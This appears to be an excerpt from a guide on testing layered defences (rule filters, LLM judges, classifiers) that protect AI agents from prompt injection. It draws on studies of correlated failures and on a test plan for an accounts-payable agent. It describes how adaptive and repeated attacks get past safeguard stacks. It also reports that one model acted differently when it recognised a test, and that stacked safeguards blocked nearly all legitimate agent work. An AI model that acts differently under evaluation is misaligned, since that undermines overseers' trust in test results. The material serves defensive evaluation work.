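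Persistence also helps attackers. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a gap in a rule layer can use it every time until someone changes the rule.

Even a single layer's miss rate depends heavily on the attacker's method. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. With the same settings, it blocked every prompt that ended in a particular string of machine-generated text (a 0% miss rate) but none of the 100 fluent English prompts generated by an automated search (a 100% miss rate).

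Testing each layer separately against an adaptive attacker and then combining the results doesn't work either, for reasons Alotaibi and Ahmed explain. The attacker may need one prompt to defeat the filter and a quite different one to defeat the judge, and neither prompt may get past both. In that case the stack is stronger than the separate results suggest. But it may also be weaker, because layers that change the text can affect how later layers perform.

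When researchers tested six safeguards separately, 47% of harmful requests got past every one, so they estimated that the six together would let through 47%. When they attacked the combined stack, 57% got through. Estimates made this way were also too low for all four pairs of safeguards they tested.

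## What measurements show about layers failing together

How far real layers are from failing independently has to be measured. The best-known experiment is forty years old and concerns ordinary software. Researchers have since asked the same question about antivirus products and, in 2026, about the layers around language models.

### Separately written programs and antivirus products

In 1986, a year after Eckhardt and Lee published their model, Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately from the same specification, students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million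 random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such inputs would have been about 126, which follows from the paper's test statistic. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so bad habits shared by classmates can't fully explain the pattern. One program from Virginia and one from California shared 325 failures, when about two would be expected if they failed independently. Several programmers had made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

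Knight and Leveson tested only one problem. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the technique still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Antivirus products are more like the layers around an agent. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) sent 1,599 malicious files from 2008 to 32 antivirus engines every day for up to a month. After they dropped the six worst engines, none of the remaining 26 caught every file every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs and 1,353 of the 2,600 possible groups of three did. Some of the benefit came from vendors taking different amounts of time to recognise a new file, since a customer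 with two products is protected as soon as the faster vendor acts.

The engines' misses probably still overlapped. If the engines had failed independently, their individual scores suggest that at most 45 pairs would have missed 0.1% or more of the tests, but 131 pairs did. This is weak evidence, because a pair reaches 0.1% if both engines miss the same two files for a month. Bishop and colleagues also tested no harmless files, so their figures show the benefit of a second engine but not its false alarms.

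Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the exercise with 42 engines and 922 files from August 2012 and got broadly similar results. They also found that some engines stopped detecting files they had caught earlier. Comodo did this with 139 files. A stack's joint miss rate can therefore rise after a vendor's update, even if the customer has changed nothing.

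*ALDR* (2011) proposes scoring stacks by the share of attacks that at least one product detects. This is hard because an email filter and an antivirus engine examine different things. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo linked the email, web address, network traffic and downloaded file from each attack so they could record which of more than 40 products caught it in any of its forms. The accounts-payable company could do the same by filing each test invoice, its extracted text, the proposed payment and the log entries under one number.

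### One rule layer and four LLM judges

Yang ran the most relevant test for agents in October 2026, using a rule layer and four AI models as judges. The test has 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands that delete data or upload passwords. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. The rule layer compares the text of each action with 174 patterns. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They saw each action without its human-written description, because the description often named the threat.

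The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and they actually both missed 1.3%, or 7 of 560. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so if its misses were independent of Opus's, both models would miss about 1.1%. They actually both missed 5.2%, or 29 of 560.

In these figures, an action counts as caught if a layer referred it to a human. In the next table, only a block counts. By that stricter standard, each layer working alone missed some harmful actions: the rule layer missed 78, GPT-5.5 55, Opus 61, Haiku 76 and Sonnet 107. The table's right-hand column comes from multiplying the corresponding miss rates.

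| Stack | Harmful actions missed together, out of 560 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 11 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 11 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 15 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 12 |
| All four judges | 19 | Fewer than 1 |
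| Rules and all four judges | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

Every pair of judges is far above the prediction, while every pair that includes the rule layer is close to it. Two judges are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and all four together to only about 1.65. The rule layer with one judge is equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1.

Using judges from different companies helped little. On the strict count, pairs of Claude models are worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude model are worth 1.34 to 1.44. This advantage is doubtful because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact version or settings. Yang also tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together are worth 1.26 layers, which is within the range for pairs of Claude models.

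### What another layer caught

A company using the three Claude judges would miss 32 of the 560 harmful actions. Adding GPT-5.5 would catch 13 of those, leaving 19. Adding the rule layer instead would catch 28, leaving four, even though the rule layer misses more than GPT-5.5 when each is used alone.

The rule layer also wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, about 7%. The DeepSeek judge wrongly flagged six of the same actions, mostly ordinary network and monitoring commands that look like data theft.

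The extra rules for cloud systems improved the rule layer's own score but caught nothing that three judges had missed. Yang looked at individual cases to find out why. In the set of actions where the extra rules caught the most additional harmful actions, all four judges had already caught every one of them. The extra rules covered cases that were easy for the judges, which increased the overlap between the rule layer and the judges.

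This was a single set of rules with fewer than 20 new catches, and better-chosen ones could have filled a real gap.

### Actions the rules were not written for

The 1,119 actions come from three sets. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions on two of them and 52.9% (46 of 87) on the third. The third set covers areas the standard rules don't target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains.

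Even if the rule layer's misses on unfamiliar actions are unrelated to a judge's, it will let through about half of the unfamiliar actions the judge misses. That is still better than having no rule layer, but the improvement is much smaller than its results on familiar actions would suggest.

The accounts-payable company could be in this position after it connects the agent to a new payroll system. Its rules were written for invoices and supplier payments, so they might fail to flag a dangerous payroll command even when no attacker is trying to evade them.

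### Referrals to a human and an unannounced change of model

Yang gives two warnings about tests of this kind. One is that results depend on how the test counts "review", a verdict that refers an action to a human. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. If referrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was the best judge in the study. Otherwise it missed 9.8%, much like the others.

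Counting referrals to a human as catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of GPT-5.5. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but it blocked only 13 of them and referred the other eight to a human.

It is fair to count referrals as catches if a clerk at the accounts-payable company checks each referred payment carefully, but they are misses if nobody is on duty and the payment goes ahead after an hour. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reports both counts. Vendors should also report both.

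The other warning is that the model that answers as the judge may not be the one requested. Yang sent the actions to Opus 5 in 112 batches, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the record of each call. The substitution affected the three sets unequally. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar set, but 32% in the set used to tune the rules. Anyone who compared the judge's results on those two sets without checking that field could have mistaken the effect of a change of model for a difference between the actions.

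Yang had planned to use only the batches answered by the majority version, but that would have left just 279 harmful actions, so the main results include both versions. The rule layer showed no clear correlation with either version.

Different versions of the same judge model can perform very differently. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in the main test, counting referrals as catches, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, missed 21 in a later one. But Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the two tests, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had only six false alarms. The overlap between layers changed much less. In the later test, which fixed the version of every Claude judge, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and pairs that included the rule layer were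 equivalent to 1.9 to 2.2.

### How much weight Yang's results can bear

Yang did not establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang set a standard for calling two layers independent, and none of the four pairs with the rule layer met it. Three of the pairs had too few shared misses to meet it even with a perfect result. The joint miss rate of 1.3% is based on only seven jointly missed actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2.6%.

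Yang also built the rule layer, and all three sets of actions come from the same project. The developers tuned the rules on one set of 300 actions, and no harmful action in that set got past both the rules and a judge. On the largest set, of 630 actions, they added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. On that set alone, the rule layer with a judge is worth 1.7 to 1.8 layers, and two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.5. The advantage of combining rules with a judge is smaller there, but using the rules from before those additions hardly changes it.

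A further test used 558 dangerous commands collected by another team. Every layer missed more than half of them, with the rule layer missing 431 and the judges between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means that two layers' misses overlap completely and 1 means that they are independent, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The pairs with the rule layer had scored about 0.9 to 1.1 in the main test. A buyer should therefore expect a judge's misses to overlap less with a rule layer's than with another judge's, but shouldn't count on the combined miss rate being close to the product of the two layers' miss rates.

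It's also unclear why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may just be hard for any language model to recognise as dangerous. This difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how Yang measured it. Disguised commands don't seem to be the cause, since two judges missed them together less often than they missed other actions, but the numbers are very small.

No one adapted the actions to get past the layers, either. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them.

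### Three meanings of "fail together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose study first appeared in August 2026, did use attackers who adapt. They put seven safeguards around a chat model and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests. Their paper separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

| Question | What each safeguard faces |
|---|---|
| Can attackers get the same harmful requests past both safeguards? | A different prompt, adapted to that safeguard |
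| Do both safeguards miss the same prompt? | The identical prompt |
| Can attackers get past the whole stack? | A prompt adapted to all the safeguards working together |

When an invoice passes through a filter and then a judge, the relevant question is whether the same prompt gets past both. A vendor that attacks each layer separately and compares which kinds of fraud succeeded has instead tested whether both layers fail on the same kinds of request.

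One of the seven safeguards, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, blocked almost everything. Among the other six, the correlation between any two ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, these figures look like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard present. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, with an average correlation of 0.62. The highest correlation between any two safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, while the correlations between unprotected runs varied by 0.094, so no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from two runs against an unprotected model.

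The safeguards still didn't fail independently. Some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered, whichever safeguard is in place, and this accounts for 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards' failures. The experiment can't show that any two safeguards share a weakness specific to that pair.

In the test with identical prompts, two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed on whatever the model answered. Two more safeguards blocked only a few prompts. A correlation of 1 would normally mean that two safeguards have the same blind spots, and a reader could have concluded that here if the test hadn't included a run without safeguards for comparison.

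A high block rate can mislead too, since a vendor could truthfully advertise one for a safeguard that adds little protection. On a second model, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 prompts (64%) but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

In attack tests, combining safeguards added little protection. None of the four tested pairs let through fewer attacks than the better safeguard in the pair did alone. The six safeguards without the classifier did somewhat better, letting through 57% of attacks when combined, compared with 65% for the best of them alone.

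Even the classifier's strength depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts in the main test but 19% under another kind of attack, which had about a thirtieth of the search budget. Therefore, no ranking of the seven safeguards would hold for every attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two small chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and current models may behave quite differently. They sent single harmful requests to a chatbot and did not test planted instructions or tool calls. On Llama-2, the more cautious model, so few attacks succeeded that the comparison with unprotected runs was too unstable to use. Their method works best where safeguards often fail, so it would reveal little about a strong stack.

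The two 2026 studies produced similar correlations, but these measure different things and don't confirm each other. Yang notes that the correlations between judges resemble those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. But Yang's layers all judged identical actions, while the earlier figures came from prompts adapted to each safeguard.

### Errors that language models share

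Other research also suggests that language models make many of the same mistakes. Yang cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which found that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they agree in most cases. A buyer needs to know how often two judges are both wrong about the same payment. The finding doesn't directly measure this, because two judges that wrongly allow a payment have necessarily given the same answer.

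*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant. According to Yang's summary, models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. If the accounts-payable agent and its judge run on similar models, the judge may accept the agent's mistake for the same reason the agent made it. This could happen without an attacker, for example when the agent follows the wrong payment procedure (T14).

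*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a panel of nine judges provided only about two effective votes. Yang points out that effective votes and equivalent layers measure different things, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. But both suggest that the number of judges a vendor uses is a poor guide to how much protection they add.

### Mixing kinds of layer

The evidence moderately favours adding a different kind of layer over adding another LLM judge. The main support is from Yang, where the rule layer's advantage appeared with judges from three companies and again when the Claude versions were held fixed. This also fits the older theory that components fail together less when different cases are difficult for them. But the evidence covers only one rule layer in one project, and that layer's advantage shrank on another team's data.

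Adding another layer of the same kind can also help. The antivirus engines all compared files with known signatures, yet many pairs caught everything in the test. Some of the benefit may have come from vendors learning about new files at different times. In Yang's test, adding a fourth judge reduced the misses from 32 to 19. A company that can't write good rules for its agent might reasonably buy another judge, as long as it doesn't estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates.

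The value of a new layer depends on whether it uses information that the other layers lack and whether it works well on the agent's actual tasks. A difference in design is not enough. The seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested worked in several different ways, but four of them stopped almost nothing on the main model.

For the accounts-payable company, that favours checks such as comparing an account number with the one on file, or adding up each supplier's payments over a week to catch the split claim (T15).

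These checks differ from the rules in Yang's test, which look for dangerous wording. An attacker can get past a wording rule by writing the command another way, but can't reword an account number to make it match the one on file. They would have to change the record, as in path C, or find another way to get paid. Yang did not test permissions or checks against company records, so the case for them is based on how they work, without a measured joint miss rate.

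## Testing the assembled stack

The most direct way to find out what a stack misses is to run an agent inside it. Layers that work well separately can stop each other from working. An agent that can't do its job is also very hard to hijack, so a test has to measure both completed work and successful attacks.

### A test procedure in seven steps

1. Fix the version and settings of the agent, its model and every layer, and record which model actually answers each call.
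2. Prepare a set of legitimate tasks and a set of attacks, and decide beforehand what counts as success for each. Use the same cases for every configuration.
3. Run the cases with no layers, with each layer alone, with the full stack, and with the full stack minus each layer in turn.
4. Change the order of the layers wherever the design allows it.
5. After each run, compare the accounts, files, messages and memory with what they should contain. Count unwanted changes even if the attack failed.
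6. Repeat the attacks, because an agent can resist one attempt and follow the next.
7. Ask testers who know the defences to attack the full stack.

In step 3, testing a layer alone shows what it can stop. Removing it from the full stack shows which attacks nothing else stops, and how many legitimate tasks the layer was causing to fail. The company also needs to test the agent with no layers, because many models ignore most planted instructions on their own. If the agent falls for 3% of attacks without the layers and 2% with them, the layers add very little protection.

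Step 5 matters because an attack that fails at its immediate goal can still do damage. For example, an attacker may fail to get a payment from the accounts-payable agent today but leave a false note in its memory (T4) that leads to a payment next month.

An attack's success rate can rise sharply with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that in a computer-use test in February 2026, a single attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, because if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed.

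### Sixty-six combinations of 13 defences

In November 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of this kind (*Defense Composer*, 2026). They built five four-layer stacks from 13 research defences against indirect prompt injection. They also tested every smaller stack that can be made by removing layers, and the agent with no layers, for a total of 66 configurations.

Each configuration ran 40 legitimate tasks and 240 attacked ones from the AgentDojo benchmark. This came to 18,480 runs, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 26,222. The table shows four configurations. Its fourth column counts attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent used any tool that can change something, such as one that sends payments or messages.

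| Configuration | Legitimate tasks completed | Attack success rate | Attacked runs with a possible change | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 15 seconds |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 23 seconds |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 935 seconds |
| Four-layer stack | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11 seconds |

The four-layer stack stopped all 240 attacks, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that result. But with the stack in place, the agent completed only two of the 40 legitimate tasks. In the attacked runs, it never sent a message, made a payment or edited a file, even when the user had asked it to. The agent was probably faster with the stack than without it because it usually failed early.

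The two-layer stack in the second row combines Delimiters, which marks where outside text begins and ends, with ToolFilter, which restricts which tools the agent can use. It let one attack through. Compared with the agent with no layers, it completed one fewer task (31) and used 40% fewer tokens. Its 47.9% in the fourth column includes changes the user wanted, so it can't be read as a rate of harm. A buyer's own test should compare each change with what the user authorised.

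### What removing one layer revealed

The 66 configurations include each of the stack's four layers alone and the stack with one layer removed at a time. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, PromptArmor neutralises suspicious passages in tool outputs, TaskShield checks proposed tool calls, and CommandSans deletes text that looks like a command.

| Layer | Tasks completed with this layer alone | Attack success with this layer alone | Tasks completed by the stack without it | Attack success against the stack without it |
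|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 67.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| TaskShield | 57.5% | 0.8% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| CommandSans | 72.5% | 8.8% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

No layer looks disastrous alone. If each layer had caused tasks to fail independently of the others, the full stack would have completed about 40% of tasks, not 5%.

Without CommandSans, the stack completed 23 tasks instead of two, and one attack in 240 succeeded instead of none. One attack could easily be chance, so on these cases CommandSans added little or no protection and reduced the number of completed tasks by 21. Testing CommandSans alone wouldn't have shown this, because on its own it reduced the number by only three.

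The number of layers did not reliably predict how many tasks the agent could complete. It completed 20.0% of tasks with Spotlighting and CommandSans, and 52.5% when PromptArmor was added between them.

### How the layers broke one another

Three of the researchers reviewed all 38 tasks that the four-layer stack failed and compared each with the same task in smaller stacks. Six failures matched something a single layer did by itself. In 18, the layers caused the failure only in combination, and in 12, one layer had changed or removed information that a later layer needed. The cause of the other two was unclear. Interaction between layers therefore accounted for 30 of the 38 failures.

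In further experiments on smaller stacks, Chen and colleagues traced such failures to three causes:

- **Lost information.** A user wanted a message posted word for word, but a layer that paraphrases text had reworded the request. The agent found the right Slack channel and posted the wrong message.
- **Wrong order.** An agent had to copy the title "Help me" into another file. CommandSans normally skips text this short, but Spotlighting had already lengthened it with markers. CommandSans then deleted "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote only "me". With the order reversed, it copied the title correctly.
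- **Over-broad changes.** Spotlighting added its marker to a file's identifier, "3", as well as to ordinary text. The agent passed the altered identifier to the file tool, which reported that no such file existed. The researchers fixed this by leaving identifiers unmarked.

The accounts-payable agent could easily have the third problem, since adding a marker to an invoice number or a bank account number would make the number useless.

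In a different repair, the researchers made the four-layer stack record where each piece of cleaned text had come from, so that later steps could use it. Completion rose from 5.0% to 35.0%, and attack success stayed at 0.0%. Removing CommandSans would still have helped more.

Repairs to a stack also need testing. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, repair six two-layer stacks. Given only the source code, Codex reduced one working stack's task completion from 100% to 71.4%. When it had 11 rules drawn from earlier repairs, it raised completion across the six stacks from 66.7% to 100%, though each stack was tested on only eight legitimate tasks.

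This experiment also shows why a tester should report runs that produced no result. No attack succeeded against the unrepaired stacks in the runs that could be scored, but if the attack had succeeded in every attacked run with a missing output, the success rate would have been 4.9%.

### Attacks tailored to each stack

Chen and colleagues then attacked three of the stacks with material designed for each one, using 100 runs per stack. They also tried the same attacks on the agent with no layers.

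| Stack | Successful attacks, out of 100 | Same attacks with no layers | Runs with a possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 8 | 18 | 31 |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 11 | 44 | 48 |
| Four-layer stack | 8 | 14 | 39 |

The four-layer stack no longer had a perfect score, and it now let through as many attacks as the two-layer stack. The two may still differ in strength, because each faced different attacks, and with eight successful attacks in 100, the true rate for similar attacks could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. But a buyer who had accepted the lost work in return for better protection would have no evidence that the four-layer stack provided it.

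An automated search did no better at distinguishing the three stacks. With up to five attempts per task, it got past each stack on one task out of eight or ten.

### How far the results apply

The drop to 5.0% depended heavily on the model. The main test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same four layers, agents using Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 47.5% and 50.0% of tasks. With the two-layer stack, they completed 62.5% and 67.5%, a far smaller gap than with Gemini. On a second benchmark, DTap, agents completed 40% of tasks with four layers and 85% with two.

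Small differences between the 66 configurations mean little, because each configuration was tested on 40 legitimate tasks and a single task changes the completion rate by 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers added 40 new tasks, the two-layer stack's overall completion rate fell from 77.5% to 70.0%, because it completed 62.5% of the new ones.

The study also covers less than its size suggests. These defences can form 19,045 ordered stacks of up to four layers, but the main test always kept the layers in their original order. The audit covered only one stack, which the researchers chose because it combined perfect security scores with very little completed work. The finding that 30 of 38 failures came from interaction may therefore not hold for other stacks. One row in the full results also shows a successful attack but no run with a possible change, a combination that the paper's definitions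 rule out.

All 13 defences were research methods running in simulated offices and banks. Commercial products may interfere with each other more or less than these did, and the accounts-payable company can find out only by testing its own stack.

### Benchmarks that adapt to the defence

Published defences have often done much worse against adaptive attackers than in their own tests. Several newer benchmarks are designed to reduce the resources adaptive testing needs, so that it can be used routinely. One is *AutoDojo*, in which Ma, Li and colleagues (June 2026) tested ten defences with five models on tasks such as banking, shopping and coding. Its simulated attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded.

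With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero in this test, but only Progent did the same against the adaptive attacker. Progent limits what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Ma and colleagues found that some other defences of this type also gave real protection, but most of the ten either prevented a lot of useful work or were insecure.

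Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request left the choice of action to whatever the agent read. "Pay invoice 4417, $2,300, to the account on file" leaves an attacker less room than "Deal with today's invoices". A test that used only precise requests would therefore make the stack look safer than it is if employees usually type requests like the second.

### How to read a laboratory's results

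AI laboratories publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good one to practise on because it reports attacks with and without safeguards. A scenario is one task with a particular attacker goal. The percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded, and the other figures are the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

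| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

In the second row, the safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. The percentage is more useful if an attacker gets one try, and the scenario count is more useful if an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic points out that this attacker had practised on the same scenarios, while most real attackers couldn't and would risk detection. A company whose agent accepts email from anyone should still pay attention to the scenario count.

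The choice of attacker can matter more than the choice of model. Against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, without safeguards, the earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. The Decoder had reported in July 2026 that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. Both results can be correct because they come from different tasks and attackers, but a 0% attack success rate means little to a buyer who doesn't know which test produced it.

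A reader should also check what "with safeguards" covers in each test. In the first three rows, the safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions. The browsing test also includes a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic doesn't report results for that classifier alone, so the table can't show how much each layer contributed or whether the layers miss the same attacks. These tables also don't show how many legitimate tasks the agent completed with the safeguards on.

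The card also describes layers interfering with each other in a commercial product. When a classifier detects possible misuse for hacking, it can hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, it handed over about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests may have differed, but Anthropic also blames the handover. The classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking seems to have made the agent more vulnerable to these attacks.

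A test with fixed attacks would have missed this. On a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attack success rates were almost the same for the older model (0.06%) and Fable 5.1 (0.07%).

Comparisons between cards can also mislead. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts, while the September card gives 4.8%. Gray Swan had changed its set of attacks in the meantime, so the model may not have become weaker. Anthropic also discloses that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking because a default setting had changed.

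The tables are worth reading as well as the summary. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers criticised that earlier card for reporting weaker protection against prompt injection under a reassuring headline. The summary of the September card mentions the Gray Swan benchmark, on which Fable 5.1 did very well, but not the 56.87% in the coding test.

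These figures are also out of date for many customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and a company that uses it needs results for that version.

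### A test plan for the accounts-payable agent

The accounts-payable company should start by building a copy of its system with a fake bank, mailbox and supplier database, which it resets after each run. It can safely remove the permission broker and see what the agent does only in this copy.

It then needs 100 legitimate tasks based on recent work, some precisely worded and some vague. About ten should involve invoices that the agent ought to hold, so that the test covers honest mistakes such as T14. For the attacks, the company could write ten versions each of T1, T4, T7, T10, T11, T12, T15, T18, T19 and T20. Testing the false note in T4 takes two sessions, one to plant it and one to see whether the agent acts on it.

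All ten versions of T20 will probably succeed, because no layer checks whether an account number in the database is correct. Leaving them out would improve the score without making the company safer. The company should report the results for each threat separately so that readers can still see how the stack did against the others.

With five layers, step 3 of the procedure requires testing 12 configurations: no layers, each of the five layers alone, the full stack, and five stacks that each omit a different layer.

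| Test | Runs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 configurations on the 100 tasks and 100 attacks | 2,400 | What each layer stops and what it costs |
| Two other orders, on the same 200 cases | 400 | Whether the order causes failures |
| Full stack on 300 more legitimate tasks | 300 | The completion rate, to within about 3 points if it is near 90% |
| Full stack on 300 new attacks of kinds the vendor says it stops | 300 | If none succeeds, a true rate of at most about 1% for such attacks |
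| Full stack on 30 attacks, 20 attempts each | 600 | Attacks that work only occasionally |
| Each layer made to crash during 20 runs | 100 | Whether attacks get through when a layer fails |
| Two expert testers for a week | About 400 | Whether people who know the stack can get past it |

Suppose the agent completes 92 of the first 100 tasks with no layers, 78 with all five, and 90 with every layer except the LLM judge. The judge, or its interaction with another layer, is then the first thing to investigate. Because every configuration faces the same tasks, the company can see which ones the agent completes again when a layer is removed. If removing a layer restores six tasks and loses none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time.

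If removing the input filter lets no extra attacks through, the filter added no protection in this test. It may still be worth keeping as a backup, since actions go ahead unchecked when the judge is down. Payments that the judge refers to an employee should have their own column in the results.

Twenty attempts are usually enough to reveal an unreliable attack. For example, an attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

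The expert testers should know the layers, their settings and the payment limits, and have a clear goal, such as getting the fake bank to pay a particular account. Their results don't give a miss rate, because they choose their own attacks and change them as they learn. If they fail, the company knows only that two people couldn't do it in a week. The company should add any successful attack to its fixed cases and rerun it after every repair.

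The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In 43% of the transcripts from a safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The audit wasn't about prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Still, the company testing its stack should use realistic names, amounts and email threads instead of "Test Supplier 1".

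The whole plan takes about 4,500 runs, or 75 hours at a minute each. Running several copies of the system at once would shorten this. Most of the human effort goes into writing the cases and the experts' week. After each update to the model or a layer, the company can rerun the original 200 cases on the full stack in under four hours.

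## Writing the verdict and its conditions

The accounts-payable company now has a threat model, a table of attack steps and a set of test results, but it still has to decide whether to use the agent. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that red-team reports can reveal unsafe behaviour, but that someone must still judge whether the risk is acceptable. The company should put that judgement in writing and keep it short enough for the finance director to read before signing.

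### Assurance cases

Engineers have an established form for this called an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a particular property. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted them.

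A company can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Suppose the evidence is that the filter caught all 300 test attacks, and the claim is that the agent won't pay a false invoice. The company must also assume that real attacks resemble the test attacks, that every invoice passes through the filter, and that the filter's settings haven't changed. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published case about an AI system for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without this kind of argument.

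Once the argument is written down, people can challenge it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it looks good. For example, a filter might let a file through if the scan takes too long. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about the evidence, the reasoning, and outside conditions that the developer can't control.

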